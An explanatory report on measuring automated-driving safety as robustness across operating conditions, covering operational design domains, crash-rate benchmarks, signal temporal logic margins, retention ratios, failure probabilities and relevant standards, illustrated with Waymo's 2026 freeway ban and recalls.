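# Can the safety of automated driving be measured as robustness across operating conditions?

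## What does it mean for an automated car to be safe within its operating conditions?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions, with no human supervising. Robotaxis are the best-known examples. Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Companies and researchers often express safety as the number of crashes per million miles and compare it with the figure for human drivers. That number is an average over everything the cars encountered on the road. Safety could instead, or also, be measured as robustness, meaning how well it holds up when conditions change, but engineers define robustness in several competing ways.

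An average crash rate can hide a hazard in one operating condition, as events in California in November 2026 show. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that a newspaper's analysis of federal data found their crash rate per million miles falling. But the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the same cars from freeways from 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety", because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* described one case where three robotaxis entered a closed work area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo replied that the recent encounters on that road had involved no injuries or collisions. If so, they made the company's crash rate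 look very slightly better, because they added miles but no crashes.

### The levels of driving automation

*J3016* (2018), from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. The level depends on the roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. The two jobs to assign are the moment-by-moment driving, which includes watching the road, and the fallback, which means dealing with the situation when the system fails or reaches its limits.

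At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, the system steers, controls the speed, or does both, while a human watches the road and remains the driver. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles the fallback, so the driver's seat can be empty, but only within stated conditions. A Level 5 system is not limited to such conditions. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5, and robotaxis without a driver operate at Level 4.

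The distinction matters for measurement because a crash record from a Level 2 car describes a person and a machine working together. Good figures may reflect an attentive driver who caught the system's mistakes. A driverless Level 4 car has nobody on board to do that. SAE International bases its levels on the role that designers intended for the system, which may differ from how it performs, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a safer car.

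### The operational design domain

The conditions attached to a Level 4 system make up its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition, which includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* describes an automatic parking feature that works at Level 4 on a fenced-off campus, so a complete description of the feature must mention the campus as well as the level.

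Such limits have physical causes. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* mentions cameras that work poorly in bright, low-angle sun and stopping distances that change on wet or icy roads. According to Hawkins, a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

Waymo's ODD in California includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways within a mapped area, at all speed limits and hours, and in all rain and fog (*Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, 2026). The only weather it excludes for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. When a car meets conditions outside the ODD, Waymo intends it to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop.

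Waymo also reserves the right to narrow its operations by time of day, road feature or weather. Its approved ODD includes all rain, but on 18 November 2026 it suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain and local flooding, as CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). NIST, the American standards institute, describes the ODD as a way for manufacturers to express their design intent. The ODD therefore records which conditions the developer meant the system to handle, but it doesn't establish that the system handles them safely. Freeways, for example, were on Waymo's list when the DMV barred its cars from them.

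A pilot can decline to fly in bad weather, but a driverless car has nobody on board to make that judgement. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) therefore argue that safety must include enforcing the car's operational design domain (ODD) and responding when a sudden change puts the car outside it. Even stopping can cause harm, since a robotaxi that halts in the road to avoid a crash may block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports from San Francisco's emergency services of robotaxis interfering with their work.

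### Risk, and when it is unreasonable

Engineers define safety in terms of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) breaks that probability down into how often a source of danger shows itself, how long the system operates where somebody could get hurt, and how likely someone or something is to bring the dangerous event under control. For example, if a car brakes too late for pedestrians, the hazard stays latent on an empty road and can cause harm only when a pedestrian steps out.

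*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) offers a way to turn this into a calculation over all the driving scenarios in the ODD. In simplified form:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity of its consequences)

Exposure here means how much the car encounters each scenario. It depends on the streets, the climate and the operator's choice of routes, so the same software carries a different risk in different places. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, Waymo's coldest city until then, gets under five. The company's earlier mileage therefore included very little driving in snow.

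A recall from the spring of 2026 also shows how safety depends on the conditions a car meets. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo's report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 driving systems that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of such flooding. These measures reduced the cars' exposure to flooding without requiring them to handle water any better.

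An automated car can be hazardous even when nothing in it has broken. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, deals with harm from malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs when a system works as built but a particular circumstance exposes an incomplete specification or a technical limitation. Construction zones exposed such a weakness in Waymo's cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that its cars might enter these zones at speed because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the zone.

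Since no driving is free of risk, the usual goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context according to valid moral concepts of society, but this sets no specific threshold. Under the United Nations and European Union approval rules that Nolte and colleagues reviewed, risk is unreasonable when its overall level is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The draft global regulation of January 2026 keeps a similar standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's summary, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under the UN rules that UN News (2026) reported in June, manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring its performance on the road. A careful driver is a stricter standard than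 the average driver in crash statistics, because those statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

A related criterion, the positive risk balance, requires only that switching the system on reduces risk on average. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) illustrates the manual-driving baseline for a traffic-jam system with 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours. The criterion is attractive because the public suffers the total of deaths and injuries. But a system can meet it and still be dangerous in one recurring situation. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA looks for a pattern of losses that it can tie to a specific behaviour or defect, and has not historically asked whether the vehicle is safer overall. A company can therefore have a good average safety record and a safety defect at the same time.

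### Crash rates, benchmarks and uncertainty

Almost every claim about the safety of an automated driving system (ADS) uses a few basic quantities. Exposure is the amount of driving done, usually in miles. The crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by the exposure, usually given per million miles. The human benchmark is the crash rate of the human drivers with whom the system is compared. The rate ratio is the system's crash rate divided by that benchmark, so a ratio below 1 means the system had fewer crashes per mile than the humans did.

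Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and has 11 injury crashes. One million of those miles and 6 of the crashes are on rainy nights. Human drivers in the same city have 4 injury crashes per million miles on rainy nights and 2 per million the rest of the time. Driving the same mix of miles as the fleet, they would have 9 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 22 crashes, or 2.2 per million.

| Condition | Exposure (million miles) | Fleet's crashes | Fleet's crash rate per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio |
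|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights | 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.50 | 0.55 to 3.26 |
| All other driving | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.65 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.89 |

The total suggests that the fleet crashes half as often as human drivers, but on rainy nights it crashed 1.5 times as often as they did. The benchmark also matters. Someone who compared the rainy-night rate of 6.0 with the all-conditions benchmark of 2.2 would get a ratio of 2.7 and blame the system for difficulties that human drivers face too.

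The last column shows the uncertainty due to chance as a confidence interval, which is the range of true rates compatible with the observed data at a stated confidence level. Because of luck, a fleet with six crashes in a million miles could have a true rate above or below six. At a true rate of 2.20 per million miles, a fleet would have six or more crashes only 2.5 percent of the time. At a true rate of 13.06, six or fewer would be just as improbable. Dividing both limits by the human benchmark of 4 gives an interval from 0.55 to 3.26, although this treats the benchmark as exactly known, which in practice it never is. The data are therefore compatible with a fleet that is much safer than humans on rainy nights or one that is three times as dangerous. For the total, the whole interval lies below 1, so the claim that the fleet is safer than humans on average is well supported, but the data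 don't prove that it is more dangerous on rainy nights.

Published studies often report percentage reductions, which are easy to convert to rate ratios. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles, a rate ratio of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

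### The question in three parts

Measuring safety as robustness requires first choosing what to measure in each operating condition. Crashes are the most direct evidence, but they are rare. Waymo reported none from its recent encounters with construction zones on Route 101, so a regulator who counted only crashes would have found nothing wrong there. Other possible measures include the margin by which a car kept to a safety rule and its performance in tests under simulated rain or darkness. These provide more data, but their link to actual harm is less certain.

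The imaginary fleet's score depends on how the results are combined. It is 0.50 if each condition is weighted by the miles driven in it, and 1.50 if only the worst condition counts. Both scores are valid, but they measure different aspects of the same cars' safety.

Which of them is useful depends on the third part, the decision the result should serve. A city that wants to know whether a robotaxi service will reduce its total injuries needs the average across the mix of conditions on its own streets. An operator deciding whether to keep its cars running on a wet night needs the figure for wet nights, and in the example one million miles were too few to determine it.

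## What could robustness mean as a measure of driving safety?

To use robustness as a measure of driving safety, somebody must first decide what has to hold up and under which changes. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these decisions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first could be the crash rate, the distance a car keeps from others or the output of its camera software. The second could be rain, darkness, a driver cutting in or noise in a sensor. A system can be robust in one of these senses but not in another.

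Researchers have proposed four families of formulas. A safety margin measures how close a drive came to breaking a rule. A retention ratio compares performance in changed conditions with performance in normal ones. A failure probability is the chance that something goes wrong when conditions vary in a stated way. Set-based measures identify the situations from which a car almost surely stays safe.

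### Safety margins

A yes-or-no check of a safety rule doesn't show how close a car came to breaking it. If a car must keep at least 2 m from other road users, it complies whether it passes a cyclist at 2.01 m or at 5 m. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a distance. They treat a drive as a signal, meaning a quantity that changes over time. The robustness degree is the distance from that signal to the edge of the set of all possible signals that satisfy the rule. It is positive if the signal is inside the set and negative if it is outside. The distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any moment.

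Fainekos and Pappas wrote their rules in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "within two seconds". Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the measure for signal temporal logic, which applies such statements directly to numerical quantities like distance and speed. The score of a complicated rule follows from the scores of its parts:

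- "the value is at least c" scores the value minus c
- "A and B" scores the smaller of the two scores, and "A or B" the larger
- "always A" scores the smallest value that A's score takes over the period
- "eventually A" scores the largest

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still defines robustness as the value minus the threshold, and takes the minimum when conditions are joined by "and".

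For the rule "always keep at least 2 m", the formula is:

score = minimum over time of (gap − 2 m) = smallest gap − 2 m

Suppose a rule requires a car to stay at least 2 m from a cyclist, and the car's gaps as it passes one are 6.0, 3.5, 2.6 and 4.0 m. The robustness score is the smallest gap minus 2 m, which is 0.6 m. If the smallest gap on a wet day is 1.7 m, the score is −0.3 m, which means the car broke the rule by 30 cm.

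*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) explains the robustness degree as the amount of noise a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. With a score of 0.6 m, the car kept the rule even if every distance reading was wrong by half a metre. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the computed score never overstates this tolerance, though it can understate it. In one of their examples, a rule containing "or" has a true degree of 2 but a computed score of 1. For a rule made up only of "always" and "and", the two are equal whenever the signal satisfies the rule, so the 0.6 m is exact.

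To compute a margin, an engineer needs a precise rule and a frequent record of where everybody was and how fast they moved. The main attraction of margins when crashes are rare is that every mile supplies data, even without a crash. The record must be frequent because the smallest gap may fall between two readings. If the gap can change by 10 m per second and the readings are 0.2 seconds apart, the gap could shrink by 1 m and recover between readings, so a score of 0.6 m would not prove that the car kept the rule.

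What the score says about safety depends on the rule. A 2 m gap that is generous beside a parked car is dangerous behind a lorry at motorway speed. When rules are combined, the score also depends on the units. Suppose the car must keep at least 2 m away and drive no faster than 15 m/s, and it came within 2.6 m and reached 14.8 m/s. The margins are 0.6 m and 0.2 m/s, and the combined score is the smaller number, 0.2, which comes from speed. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin is 54 − 53.28 = 0.72, so the combined score for the same drive is 0.6, which comes from distance. Somebody therefore has to decide how many metres of distance should count the same as one metre per second of speed.

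Donzé and Maler noticed that the score also doesn't capture timing. If a rule requires a car to slow to 0.5 m/s or less within ten seconds of a fault, a car that stops after 3 seconds and one that stops after 9.9 both score 0.5 m/s, because both reach zero speed. Yet the second nearly missed the deadline. Donzé and Maler therefore added time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time without changing whether the car meets the rule. If both cars reach 0.5 m/s just before they stop, the first could have slowed about 7 seconds later and still met the rule, but the second only about 0.1 seconds later.

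There are many other ways to measure how close a drive came to danger, and they often disagree. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023), which was funded by NHTSA, compared 33 metrics dating from 1967 to 2022, in 51 variants. One of the oldest, time to collision, is the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles keep their speeds. The data came from normal highway driving and from crashes and near misses, all involving one vehicle following another. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the average pair of metrics scored 0.650. So even in one of the simplest traffic situations, the choice of metric can decide which driver looks safer.

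A margin describes one drive, so it can't show on its own what happens when the weather changes. For a similar reason, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) renames the score "STL satisfaction value" and reserves the word "robustness" for how a system copes with deviations. Margins are evidence about robustness only when somebody compares them across conditions, for example by comparing the smallest gaps from a thousand dry drives with those from a thousand wet ones.

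### Retention ratios

The most direct way to make that comparison is to divide:

retention ratio = performance in the changed condition ÷ performance in the normal condition

If a camera system detects 95 of 100 pedestrians in clear air and 76 of 100 in fog, its retention ratio is 76 ÷ 95 = 0.80. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 on neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes a similar measure based on the difference in performance instead of the ratio. The tester applies the same procedure in expected and unexpected conditions and counts the system as robust if performance drops by less than a threshold chosen in advance.

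To measure robustness, a tester needs just one measure of performance and two sets of results that differ, as far as possible, only in the condition of interest. This is easy to arrange with simulated fog but harder on the road, where rain also changes how many people are out and how they drive.

The ratio has a more basic problem, however, because it can favour the more dangerous system. Consider two systems whose crash rates are known exactly:

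| System | Crashes per million miles, clear | Crashes per million miles, rain | Increase in rain | Million miles per crash, clear | Million miles per crash, rain | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 200% | 5.00 | 1.67 | 0.33 |

The last column uses miles per crash, so that a higher number means better performance. In rain, A keeps 83 percent of its clear-weather performance and B only a third. B also looks less robust when measured by differences, because its crash rate rises by 0.4 and A's by 0.2. Yet B is safer in both conditions, and its crash rate in rain is lower than A's in clear weather. B would therefore have fewer crashes than A over the same miles with any mix of clear weather and rain.

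The ratio also creates a bad incentive. B could reach a perfect retention ratio of 1 if its clear-weather rate rose from 0.2 to 0.6, even though it would then be less safe. A developer who improves the software only for clear weather makes the car safer overall but lowers its ratio. Retention therefore can't measure safety by itself.

The ratio can still serve as a warning. B's crash rate tripled in rain, so heavier rain may raise it further. If going from rain to a downpour multiplied each car's crash rate by the same factor as rain did, A would have 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 crashes per million miles and B would have 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, making A the safer car. The table doesn't establish that the trend continues, but an operator that plans to use B in worse weather has a reason to test it there first. The ratio is most informative alongside the crash rates used to calculate it.

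### Failure probabilities

Instead of comparing two conditions, an analyst can let conditions vary as they do in service and ask how often the system fails:

failure probability = sum over all conditions of (share of driving in the condition × probability of failure in it)

This is the scenario-based risk calculation described earlier, except that it leaves out the severity of the consequences. It requires a list of conditions, an estimate of how common each one is, and a clear definition of failure.

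*Statistical Robustness for Automated Driving Software* (Ngo, 2021) gives examples of robustness for individual pieces of software. One is whether an object detector's probability of changing its output when its input is disturbed stays below one in a billion during an hour of operation. Ngo takes that figure from the strictest level of ISO 26262. Checking this by driving would take at least a billion hours, or about thirty billion miles, which Ngo calls impossible even in simulation.

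Statistical methods for rare events can reduce the number of simulations needed. The draft standard 24029-3 mentions multi-level splitting, which approaches a rare failure in stages. Suppose that one simulated drive in 100 brings the car within 5 m of a pedestrian. The analyst restarts many simulations from those moments, and 1 in 100 comes within 2 m. The analyst then restarts many more from these closer approaches, and 1 in 100 ends in contact. The estimated probability of contact is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, and no stage needed millions of runs. The estimate depends on how accurate the simulator is, especially in the unusual situations that matter most here.

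The result, like the risk, depends on how common each condition is locally. Suppose a system fails on one trip in a million in clear air and on ten in a million in fog. If 1 percent of trips are foggy, it fails on 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 trips per million overall. In a city where 20 percent are foggy, it fails on 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.8 trips per million.

A safety figure can be almost meaningless when nobody states the mixture of operating conditions behind it. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that drives one mile without a crash from the Empire State Building to Times Square at 6 p.m. on a weekday. A standard calculation from crash-free mileage shows only, with 90 percent confidence, that the car causes at most 90 million deaths per 100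 million miles. The calculation gives the same result for a mile on empty streets at 3 a.m.

The definition of failure is a further difficulty. Ngo's detector fails when its output changes, but a changed output need not cause harm. The detector might lose a pedestrian for a fraction of a second while the car is already braking. Conversely, a detector that misses the same pedestrian in both the clean and the disturbed image has stable output, so it would not count as failing. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, point to earlier work that treats safety as a property of the whole system and calls for research linking the performance of AI components to the safety of the whole system. Until that link is established, a detector's low failure probability is only indirect evidence about crashes.

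### Regions of safe states

Weng and colleagues split the problem into where the vehicle is safe and how safe it is there. They describe each moment of driving as a state. When one car follows another, the state consists of their speeds and the gap between them. At each time step, the following car's behaviour and outside disturbances, such as the lead car braking, produce a new state.

A region Φ of these states is "almost robustly forward invariant" if a car inside it is almost certain to be inside it one step later:

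probability that the next state lies outside Φ < ε, for every state in Φ

(The paper's formula uses the whole state space, but its explanation requires Φ there.) If the region Φ also contains no crash states, the vehicle is "ε-almost safe" in it, where the small number ε indicates how safe.

The method finds both from recorded driving. It first collects the states from crash-free drives and removes any that the data connect to a drive that ended in a crash. It then draws a tight boundary around the remaining states, replays the recorded steps in random order, and counts how many steps in a row (N) start and end inside the boundary.

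The limit on ε follows from simple probability. If the car left the region with probability ε at each step, it would stay inside for N steps in a row with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to a small number β and solving gives:

ε = 1 − exp(ln β ÷ N), with confidence 1 − β

Weng and colleagues use β = 0.001, for a confidence of 99.9 percent. Since ln β is −6.908, ε is about 0.000069 when N = 100,000. They then average this limit over the possible orders of replay.

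Weng and colleagues compared two versions of a standard car-following program in simulation. The cautious version stays at least 4 m and 4 seconds behind the leader but can only brake gently, at 2 m/s². The close follower can follow at 0.5 m and 0.1 seconds but can brake at 9 m/s². In ordinary simulated traffic, the cautious version had the larger safe region, with 33 percent of the state space against 26 percent. In a simulated version of the European NCAP emergency-braking tests, where the car ahead behaves more aggressively, the close follower had the larger region, with 20 percent against 6 percent. A change in the behaviour of other traffic reversed the order of the two systems, and a single score from ordinary traffic would not have shown this. Weng and colleagues conclude that comparing the safety of two vehicles usually involves several dimensions.

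The same experiment also exposes a weakness in the measure. In ordinary traffic, the close follower drove 5,726 km without a crash, while the cautious version's data included at least one crash. Weng and colleagues nevertheless consider the cautious version mostly safer, partly because its ε was lower, at 0.000051 against 0.000077. But they removed the states connected with crashes before calculating ε, so it describes the car's behaviour only within the remaining region, and a low value is compatible with crashes outside it.

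The limit on ε also depends heavily on the amount of data. In recordings from German highways, the limit was 0.000057 for cars and 0.000298 for trucks, and Weng and colleagues interpret the truck drivers' behaviour as more dangerous. But the recordings held 5.9 times as much safe driving by cars (3,276 km) as by trucks (552 km), and the limit for trucks was 5.2 times the limit for cars. Since the limit is roughly inversely proportional to N, the smaller quantity of truck data could account for most or all of the difference. By average time to collision, trucks were very slightly safer than cars.

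Each ε applies to a single time step, so even a small value can allow frequent departures from the safe region. At ten steps per second, or 36,000 per hour, an ε of 0.00005 would allow 36,000 × 0.00005 = 1.8 departures per hour. A departure isn't a crash, but it takes the car into states that the data don't show to be safe. Complicated traffic has many such states. With several vehicles and pedestrians, each state takes 17 numbers to describe, and the safe region from 41 km of Waymo data covered about 1 percent of the possible states.

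Weng and colleagues assume that the next state depends only on the present one and that the samples are independent of each other and represent normal driving. They acknowledge that real datasets may not satisfy these assumptions, so their results for the highway and Waymo data may not represent actual safety.

Weng and colleagues' treatment of weather matters most for the question of operating conditions. The case studies count weather and road friction among the disturbances, so a wet road and a dry one can share the same region and ε. They note that the state could include weather if the data recorded it. An analyst could then build separate regions for dry and wet roads and see which combinations of speed and gap stop being safe in the rain. That would be more useful to an engineer than a ratio, but it would need enough driving in each kind of weather to fill both regions.

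### The baseline, the average and the car that slows down

None of these formulas determines what the car should be compared with. Suppose that human drivers have 2.0 crashes per million miles in clear weather and 4.0 in rain. System A's crash rate rises from 1.0 in clear weather to 1.2 in rain, but its rate ratio to human drivers falls from 0.50 (1.0 ÷ 2.0) to 0.30 (1.2 ÷ 4.0). B's rate ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so its advantage over human drivers shrinks but remains larger than A's. The rate ratio suits a decision about whether to replace human drivers on a wet day. Deciding whether to run the service at all that day requires the absolute crash rate, since passengers could also stay at home.

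A definition must also specify whether good results can compensate for bad ones. The usual score in signal temporal logic takes the worst moment of a drive, so a single moment at 2.1 m counts the same as an hour at 2.1 m. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) offers a score based on averages instead, but a high average can hide a violation. If nine drives have a margin of 3 m and a tenth has −0.3 m, the average is 2.67 m. Ten drives at 0.6 m have a much lower average, though none of them broke the rule. Anyone who combines results for rain, darkness and road works faces the same choice, and it can change the verdict on a whole fleet.

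For driving, it makes more sense to define robustness as keeping risk low, even if the car's speed changes, than as keeping its output unchanged. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h), needs one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 25 + 25² ÷ (2 × 5) = 87.5 m. If fog cuts its view to 50 m, it can no longer stop within the distance it can see. Slowing to 17.9 m/s (about 64 km/h) reduces the stopping distance to 50 m. Under a definition that requires unchanged output, the slower car would count as less robust, although slowing kept it safe.

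Stopping altogether is harder to classify. Under the draft standard 24029-3, a system can achieve robustness by handing control to an operator when it detects certain circumstances, and the assessment can then focus on how reliably it detects them. The equivalent for a driverless car is to pull over or refuse the trip. A car that refuses every trip in fog has no crashes in fog, but it also has no miles there, so its crash rate in fog is undefined. A car that stops in the road also still poses some risk, as the blocked ambulances in San Francisco showed. The clearest solution is to publish both how safely the car drives in each condition and how much of the requested driving it does. Without the second number, a company could improve its record in fog by withdrawing its cars when the fog is worst.

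### How standards define robustness

The main standards define robustness in similar words, but small differences change which system ranks as more robust. *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, reproduces a 2010 definition from the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE. The software-quality site arc42 reproduces the newer definition for AI from ISO/IEC 25059. The European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be robust, but leaves most requirements for road vehicles to the separate law on vehicle approval.

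| Document | What has to hold | Under which conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of 2010 | The system functions correctly | Invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | The level of functional correctness | Any circumstances |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025) | The level of performance | Any circumstances |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level" of robustness, and as much resilience as possible | Errors, faults and inconsistencies |

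The 2010 wording concerns whether the system works correctly in difficult conditions. If that means driving without crashing, B is more robust, because it has half as many crashes as A in rain. The two later ISO/IEC definitions concern whether the system maintains its level of performance, which A does better. A company could therefore truthfully call either car more robust, depending on which standard it chose.

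"Any circumstances" is also impossible to satisfy literally, since no car drives well through a deep flood. The draft standard 24029-3 makes the phrase workable by requiring the organisation to define the intended domain of use and the kind of disturbance. It separates robustness within that domain from robustness outside it. For Waymo's cars in California, heavy rain would fall inside the domain and widespread snow outside. Robustness also covers changes in the mix of familiar conditions. The draft's example is a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women whose actual users are 80 percent men. A robotaxi service that moves to a rainier city faces a similar change.

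The draft doesn't choose between the four families. Besides performance drops, it describes estimates of the smallest disturbance that changes a network's decision, which resemble a safety margin, the probability of violating a robustness property, and "reachability", which is whether a system in operation can end up in a given set of states. For the drop in performance and the probability of violation, the organisation must set a threshold in advance and justify it. A system could meet one threshold and miss the other, and the definition of robustness would not resolve the conflict. An earlier part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), distinguishes demonstrating robustness with statistics from proving it with formal mathematical methods.

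Tamponi and colleagues find a similar gap in the AI Act, whose robustness article contains no metrics or acceptable limits. They propose common principles for all AI systems and separate standards that identify the relevant disturbances and tests for each field.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the beginning of such a standard for road vehicles, but it contains no robustness threshold for judging whether a vehicle is safe. In it, ISO (2024) adopts general AI definitions except where they conflict with those used in safety engineering. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so developers must build a safety argument for each project. Nolte and colleagues add that the document doesn't connect the safety analysis of the whole vehicle with the analysis of its AI components. In October 2026, ISO listed a standard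 in preparation, ISO 8800-1, that will define the vocabulary of AI safety for road vehicles.

The draft 24029-3 currently gives more practical guidance. It requires developers to evaluate each disturbance separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. Its example for an autonomous vehicle starts by dividing the surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions.

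## How should operating conditions be divided, and what do the categories miss?

Engineers divide operating conditions into categories because they cannot measure how robust a system is to every condition at once. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, consider the overall robustness of an AI system generally impractical to measure, but think that testers can assess robustness to specific, well-defined conditions. The relevant conditions depend on the system. Fog and heavy rain matter for the driverless regional train in their case study, but not for a vehicle used only inside a factory.

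A condition category is a class of external conditions, such as rain or darkness. A cell is a combination of categories, such as rain at night on a fast road. Calculating a crash rate for a cell requires first defining the cell's boundaries.

### The standard taxonomies

The most influential division comes from PAS 1883, a specification that Khastgir (2020) wrote for the British standards body BSI under the title *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. It has three branches:

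- **Scenery** covers things that stay in place, including road types, lanes, signs, road surfaces, junctions, tunnels and road works.
- **Environmental conditions** cover weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and connectivity, which means the car's links to positioning satellites, other vehicles and roadside equipment.
- **Dynamic elements** cover other traffic and the automated vehicle's own speed.

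ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, has the same three branches. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into guidance for applying ISO 34503.

Some conditions fall into unexpected categories. PAS 1883 puts rain under environment but wet and flooded roads under scenery, because they describe the road surface. An analyst who selects only the miles driven during rainfall will miss those driven on roads still wet after a shower. ISO 34503 classes any object with a fixed location as scenery, even if its state changes, so traffic lights are scenery too. Both standards treat all attributes as equally important, so they don't identify the most dangerous conditions.

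ASAM, an association that develops standards for automotive software and testing, released its OpenODD standard in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). OpenODD provides a data model and file formats for describing an ODD in a form that computers can process, but the categories come from a separate taxonomy, such as the one in PAS 1883. In an earlier concept document, ASAM explained that with such a description, developers could quantify how often a car meets each attribute value and how it performs there, both of which are needed to calculate a crash rate by condition.

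The Operating Envelope Specification (OES) from the standards institute NIST is a structured description of the driving environment, whereas an ODD records the manufacturer's design intent. NIST intends the OES as a basis for calculating how a vehicle performs in that environment. Infrastructure designers and the owners and operators of automated vehicles could use it to decide whether conditions suit automated driving, and a car could use it while driving. NIST later combined the OES with measurable specifications of how a vehicle should behave.

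ISO 34503 similarly distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the set of real conditions where a system will have to work. Snow in a robotaxi's city belongs to the target domain even if the ODD excludes it. The target domain provides the exposure for measuring robustness, and the car will need to stop or stay parked in any of its conditions that fall outside the ODD.

### The ODD as a set of allowed values

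Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, expresses this relationship mathematically. Each attribute, such as road type, has a set D of possible values. The operational domain (OD) contains every combination that takes one value from each set, and the ODD contains the combinations that satisfy the system's specification:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

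ODD = all combinations in the OD for which the specification is true

In Shakeri's example, the road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent, which gives six combinations. The ODD of a system designed only for motorways without pedestrians contains one of the six. If the specification also limits the speed to 60 km/h, the ODD contains infinitely many values because speed is continuous, but three short statements still define it. The car checks whether it is inside its ODD by measuring the current values and testing whether all three statements are true.

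Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification allows every value of any attribute it doesn't mention. One of his examples is smoke, which a car may have no sensor to detect. If the specification doesn't mention smoke, even thick smoke doesn't take the car outside its operational design domain (ODD).

ASAM's concept document offers a choice between this permissive mode and a restrictive one, which excludes whatever the specification doesn't mention. A blank ODD allows nothing in restrictive mode, but in permissive mode it allows everything in the taxonomy, including lanes only 1.5 m wide. Restrictive mode is safer, but it can't exclude a condition that the taxonomy has no attribute to describe.

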